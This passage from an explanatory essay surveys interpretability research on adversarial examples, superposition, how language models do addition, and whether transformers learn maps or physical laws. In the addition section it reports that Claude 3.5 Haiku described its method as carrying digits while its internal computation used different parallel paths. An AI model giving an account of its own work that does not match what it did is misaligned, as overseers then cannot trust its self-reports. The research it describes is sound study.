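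In another version, the researchers chose each wrong label at random, and accuracy rose to 63.3 per cent. This version is weaker evidence, because the changes may include faint traces of patterns that people do use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier that could use only robust patterns. Its accuracy was 23.5 per cent with the random labels but 6.8 per cent with the fixed ones, which is worse than guessing.

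### Why one attack fools many networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools others with different designs and training images. On the task account, this *transfer* happens because the fragile patterns are in the photographs, so separate networks learn many of the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation by training five network designs on the mislabelled images they had made with a sixth network. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the sixth network's adversarial examples, though five designs are a small sample. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from a circuit traced in one network.

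Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between designs, but poorly between networks trained with labels and networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture, even when the design was the same. Fragile patterns from a network trained with labels were also much less useful to the other kinds. On CIFAR-10, where 1 means as useful as the full photographs, the fragile patterns scored 0.31 with the training method that suited them least, and the robust ones 0.79. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile patterns are shortcuts, not real features. An explanation based on the task should also lead us to expect this result, since a pattern that predicts labels need not help to fill in a picture. But the result means that the data alone don't determine which patterns a network will learn.

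It is also unclear how blind people are to these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the findings, describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an adversarial image. They scored well above chance on most of the images.

### Attacks that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that every attempt to reproduce them succeeded, including those by two researchers who had been sceptical. The commenters disagreed more about what the results mean.

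The most important counterexample comes from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran looked for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained on the same task, still gave the right answer. With two different limits on the size of the change, the attacks had these effects:

| Attack | Fools its target | Fools a new network | Accuracy of a network trained on the mislabelled images |
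|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6%, 99.9% | 52.1%, 82.5% | 23.7%, 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6%, 99.3% | 0.8%, 1.7% | 2.5%, 2.8% |

So some adversarial examples contain no pattern that is useful for classifying normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues agree and say they never claimed otherwise. They had proposed a link between whether adversarial examples fool other networks and whether a new network can learn from them to classify normal photographs. The result strengthens that link, because the examples that didn't do the first didn't do the second either.

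Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile patterns. The pictures are all black or all white with a little noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A simple rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had learned nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every new picture. To fit a wrongly labelled picture, a network has to change its answer abruptly between nearly identical pictures. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrong labels in real datasets, including CIFAR, and evidence that fitting them makes networks more vulnerable, but removing the wrong labels was not enough to make networks robust.

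Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the altered pixels were needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training photographs that it got wrong, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered photographs reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on correctly labelled ones. On Wallace's reading, the wrong labels pass on information about the first network. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the labels pass on useful patterns. If the first network labels a horse on grass "frog", the second can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. Nakkiran's attacks support this reply, because their labels also came from a trained network but taught nothing useful.

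### Features that share directions

A rival explanation starts inside the network. A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of features. It can do so if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement called *superposition*. The cost is interference. If feature *i* is active to the degree *a*ᵢ along the direction **v**ᵢ (of length 1), then reading feature *j* gives

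*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features. Normally few features are active at once and the sum is small. An attacker can activate many at once. Suppose the limit is 0.05 per feature, and 20 features each overlap with the target by 0.1. Raising the target directly adds 0.05 to its reading, and raising the other 20 adds 20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1, which triples the effect.

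*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that receive evidence for several classes and must pick the class with the most. A narrow layer forces the classes to share directions. Because the rule is known, the researchers could count an attack as successful only if the right answer had not changed. The attacks closely matched the directions calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97), but this is weak evidence, because in a linear network an attack that follows the gradient ends up near the calculated direction whether or not features overlap. Stronger evidence came from widening the layer until every class had its own direction, after which none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

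Stevinson and colleagues also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was unrelated, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, 33 per cent transferred. When neighbouring classes on a ring tended to occur together, all the networks arranged them in the same order, and 98 per cent transferred. As with the months, the statistics of the data determine the geometry, so this explanation also depends on facts about the task.

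The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. An attack that makes a classifier label a truck as a car also makes "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely, and Stevinson and colleagues could predict such side effects from the overlaps in the last layer. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed CIFAR-10's ten classes into two dimensions, but that network classified only 59 per cent of images correctly. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

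Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In small networks, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. In a full-size classifier, they had to estimate superposition from how well a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations. Reconstruction was better for robust networks, which suggests they had less superposition. Attacks also nearly tripled the number of active features in the last stage, from 126 to 351. They list six known facts about adversarial examples that superposition could explain, but it is easy to fit an explanation to facts that are already known.

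*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) later found evidence against them by measuring how many features a layer effectively represents per unit. Adversarial training lowered this number when the task was hard or the network was small. When the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, adversarial training could raise the number while still making the network more robust. The total amount of superposition therefore can't determine a network's vulnerability, though the particular arrangement of the features still might.

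### An experiment to separate the accounts

| Observation | Fragile patterns in the data | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled images teach normal classification | Predicted | Possible, if attacks activate useful features |
| Stripped images make ordinary training more robust | Predicted | No obvious reason |
| Attacks transfer | Networks learn the same patterns | Networks arrange features alike |
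| Some attacks neither transfer nor teach | Needs another cause, such as overfitting | Possible, if the interference is peculiar to one network |
| Attacks shift unrelated classes in a regular way | No prediction | Predicted |
| Widening the layer stops attacks in small networks | No prediction | Predicted |

Either cause can be enough by itself. The sum of 3,000 numbers is easy to fool even though it is a single feature with nothing to interfere with it. The small networks with a narrow layer are also easy to fool, although their data contain no fragile patterns. How much each cause contributes in a real classifier is still unknown.

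Training two new networks on the mislabelled photographs, one ordinary and one prevented from using superposition, could show whether the attacks work by altering patterns in the photographs or by interference. If they alter patterns, both networks should learn to classify normal photographs, and the original attacks should fool both. If they work by interference, the network without superposition should learn much less and resist the attacks. For comparison, both kinds of network would also need training on correctly labelled photographs, because preventing superposition might make a network worse at everything. Nobody can yet run the full experiment because, as Gorton and Lewis point out, there is no known way to control superposition throughout a real network. A partial version is possible at the last layer, where Stevinson and colleagues already control the number of dimensions.

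## When a network does not use the ideal solution

An accurate image classifier may rely partly on patterns that people don't use. Good performance can also mislead when a task has an exact rule. A network may nearly always add correctly without having learned arithmetic, give good directions without having learned a street map, or predict a planet's position without having learned a law of motion. In each case, researchers have tested what the network learned by looking inside it or by giving it a slightly different task.

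### How language models add

The false carrying variable in Llama 3.1 8B came from expecting a language model to add the way people do on paper. Three teams have studied what models do when they must answer without writing out any working, and their descriptions look very different.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which correctly answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of sums of numbers below 100. The models place each number on circles like those in modular addition, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also along a direction in which the activations rise steadily with the number. A circle combined with this steady rise makes a helix.

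To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers swapped its activations for different numbers. If the model is adding 20 and 30, replacing its activations for 20 with those for 60 should favour the answer 90. Replacing the full activations raised the new answer's score by 8.34 on average. Activations rebuilt from only the helix's nine components raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose compression to nine components raised it by 6.13.

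Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention brings the two helices together, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. But they could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines that distinguishes the clock algorithm. The pizza algorithm also ends with waves for the sum, so finding those waves doesn't reveal how the model computed them.

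In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked at individual units in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units in each of the later layers were enough to explain most of its accuracy on a given operation. Many of these units follow simple rules. One responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such units each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

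The researchers matched 91 per cent of the important units to a rule, although a 60 per cent overlap was enough to count as a match. Disabling all the units for one rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on the problems where that rule should help, and by less on other problems. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching units than the ones it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the matching units gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

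Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, using a feature for 6 plus 9 that leads to sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. The rough path handles the carrying because its estimate already includes the units, and that estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the correct sum.

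The same 6-plus-9 feature is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. It helps the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This test on the original model is stronger evidence than the graph alone.

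When asked how it had got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before. According to the researchers, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add by a different process, so its description need not match its method. A model's account of its own method may therefore just repeat the textbook theory of the task.

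### Whether the accounts of addition conflict

Much of the difference is in how the teams describe similar things:

| Part of the answer | Helix | Heuristics | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Circles of period 2, 5 and 10 | Rules about remainders, such as odd or even | 6 plus 9 ends in 5 |
| Rough size | Circle of period 100 and the steady rise | Rules about ranges, such as 150 to 180 | The sum is near 92 |

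A model needs the small circles to distinguish nearby numbers clearly. On the circle of period 100, 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart, so a wave that peaks at 1 for 95 is still at 0.998 for 96. The corresponding wave falls to 0.81 on the circle of period 10 and to −1 on the circle of period 2. But 95 and 105 have the same position on all the small circles, so only the large circle and the steady rise can separate them.

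The 28 units that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B can be described both as heuristics and as parts of a wave calculation. A single unit looks like a heuristic. One, for example, responds to every odd sum. But the units can be grouped by period, and each group's combined output indicates the sum's position on the circle with that period. Disabling just the two units for odd and even sums moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, as the wave calculation implies.

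The teams still disagree about how much of a model's arithmetic a short description can cover. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's most important units with formulas based on the helix, the model kept about 75 per cent of the performance it had with the real units. The helix also did worse than general-purpose compression on three other tasks, including division that drops the remainder. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to steer Llama's answers. Goodfire, the company behind much of that research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Nobody has applied all three methods to one model, so what holds for Llama may not hold for Claude.

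Errors can also arise after the addition. According to *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered every question about adding months when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3 per cent of all questions with sums up to 96. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from month questions into ordinary sums, Llama gave the right sum in 63 per cent of the cases where it had named the wrong month. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. Further training on month questions sharpened the decimal circles the model already had.

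None of the three accounts includes a carried digit, and nobody could have chosen between them from the rules that define addition. With hindsight, the task does explain the decimal periods. A transformer trained only on addition can also learn a complete procedure. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) reports fully verifying one that adds many-digit numbers, then inserting it into a larger network that also learned to subtract. The general-purpose models in these studies date from 2021 to 2024 and had to answer in a single step, so their error rates are weak evidence of how well current models add, since those can write out their working or run a program.

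### Directions without a map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan. They took the start and end of each journey from taxi records and generated the routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training example listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from the shortest routes, another from the routes that were shortest after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

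On journeys they hadn't seen, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were possible, and 97 per cent of those from the first network were the shortest. Linear probes could usually read the current intersection from the activations. These results alone would suggest that the networks had learned the map.

A high rate of legal moves can be very weak evidence that a network keeps track of the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. It can make an illegal move only once a column is full. To find out whether a network distinguishes two situations, researchers have to examine sequences of moves long enough to be legal in one and illegal in the other.

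They therefore compared whole sequences of turns:

1. *Compression.* Take two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both.
2. *Distinction.* Take two different situations. The network should accept the continuations that are possible in one but not in the other. *Recall* is the share of these that it finds, and *precision* is the share of the differences it finds that are real.

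A perfect map would score 1 on every measure:

| Trained on | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's routes implied. Their program started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be explained without one. Even for the network trained on wandering, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. Occasional errors in following a correct map do not explain this, because when the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

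The flaws mattered when the researchers forced detours by replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. With a 10 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, the network trained on shortest routes completed only 8 per cent of its journeys. The network trained on wandering completed all of its journeys at that rate, and 74 per cent of them with a 75 per cent chance of a detour.

The network trained on varied street lengths had about 17 times as many weights as the network trained on shortest routes and 14 times as much text, but did no better. This is evidence against the explanation that the failing networks were too small or had too little data. The network trained on wandering was the same size as the one trained on varied street lengths and had about three times as much data. The variety of the routes seems to matter more than their number, though the experiment did not vary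 the two separately. Networks trained on the board game Othello followed the same pattern. One trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as it met forced moves, while one trained on synthetic games did well.

A second reply is that the tests used the wrong ideal. The first network was trained to predict shortest routes, so its ideal solution gives almost no probability to legal turns off the shortest route. A perfect predictor would therefore have scored badly on recall, which counts every possible route. A detour also creates a journey unlike any in the training data, and the training objective doesn't constrain the network's predictions there. But this reply doesn't account for the low compression scores. A perfect predictor would have passed that test, because the shortest route from an intersection to a destination is the same however the driver got there.

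### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits has got as far as Newton. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the next position were almost perfect (*R*² above 0.9999).

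They did not look for the force in the activations. They reasoned that someone who understands a system can learn new facts about it from a few examples, and built a test on this idea:

1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state of the system, which here means the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Train the network a little further to predict that quantity, using a small number of examples.
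3. See what it predicts for other orbits. Similar states should get similar predictions, and different states different ones.
4. Repeat with many invented quantities, because any single one might be easy or hard by accident.

The orbit network did poorly across 100 such quantities. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

Next, the researchers trained the orbit network to predict the force itself. They then used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. The program recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a model that was given the true state. From the orbit network's predictions for five collections of solar systems, it produced five different and meaningless formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). These results show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's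 law, or any one law consistently. The five formulas are probably not laws that the network follows either, since such a program will fit some formula to almost any numbers.

The test of force was also harder than it looks, because the force on a light planet is proportional to its mass, but its mass barely affects its path. The planet's positions alone are enough to work out its acceleration, but give very little information about the force. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas did not contain the distance.

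### Whether the objective required Newton's law

Newton's law generated the training data, but the network only had to predict the next position. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. A network could reach the ideal solution by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it, without representing a force. The researchers chose Newton's law as the standard because they wanted to know whether prediction leads to deeper understanding. That is a reasonable question, but it is different from whether the network had learned its task.

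Vafa and colleagues found evidence in Othello that the objective shapes what information a network keeps. They took networks that predicted moves and trained them to reconstruct the board as well. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. In the invented-quantity test, networks also tended to confuse positions that had the same legal moves. The networks seem to have kept mainly the information about the board that they needed to choose a legal move.

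This contrasts with the small network trained on the XOR process, whose activations distinguished beliefs even when those beliefs gave the same odds for the next symbol. The type of network may matter, since a transformer can look back at earlier moves and a recurrent network can't. On the simple task of tracking a position among five places on a line, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike, while an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78.

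Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the orbit network's failure to design choices in the 2025 study, which had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, two neighbouring bins are as unrelated as two random words, so the network has to learn which positions are close together. It learned this only partly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representations of the bins with an *R*² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of representing a force that depends on distance.

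Liu and colleagues measured this effect in small networks that predicted a simple wave. With *V* bins and *D* training tokens, the error in the recovered positions was roughly

1 − *R*² = 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same accuracy. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less and less, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot. So the original network failed partly because it had too little data, but adding more would have been an inefficient fix.

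Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. In the 2025 study, this had worked less well than bins, and they identified one reason. When the network predicts a long orbit, it uses its own earlier predictions as input, so small errors build up. Adding noise to the inputs during training made the network more resistant to these errors, and ordinary numbers then worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

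The remaining choice was how much of the past the network could see. With a long history, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With a very short one, Liu and colleagues report, it represented Newton's forces. Some simple physics suggests why. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. In one time step of 0.2, it moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Another step in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration towards the sun subtracts 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimal places. Two positions are too few for a network to trace the curve from them alone, and the acceleration provides the missing information.

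The result revises the conclusion of the 2025 study, because a transformer can represent Newton's forces after learning only to predict positions. It also means that the task does not determine whether a network will learn ellipses or forces, since both lead to the right predictions. Liu and colleagues tried a short history because they knew that Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity. Their theory of the task helped them build a network that represents forces, although it had been a poor guide to what the original network contained.
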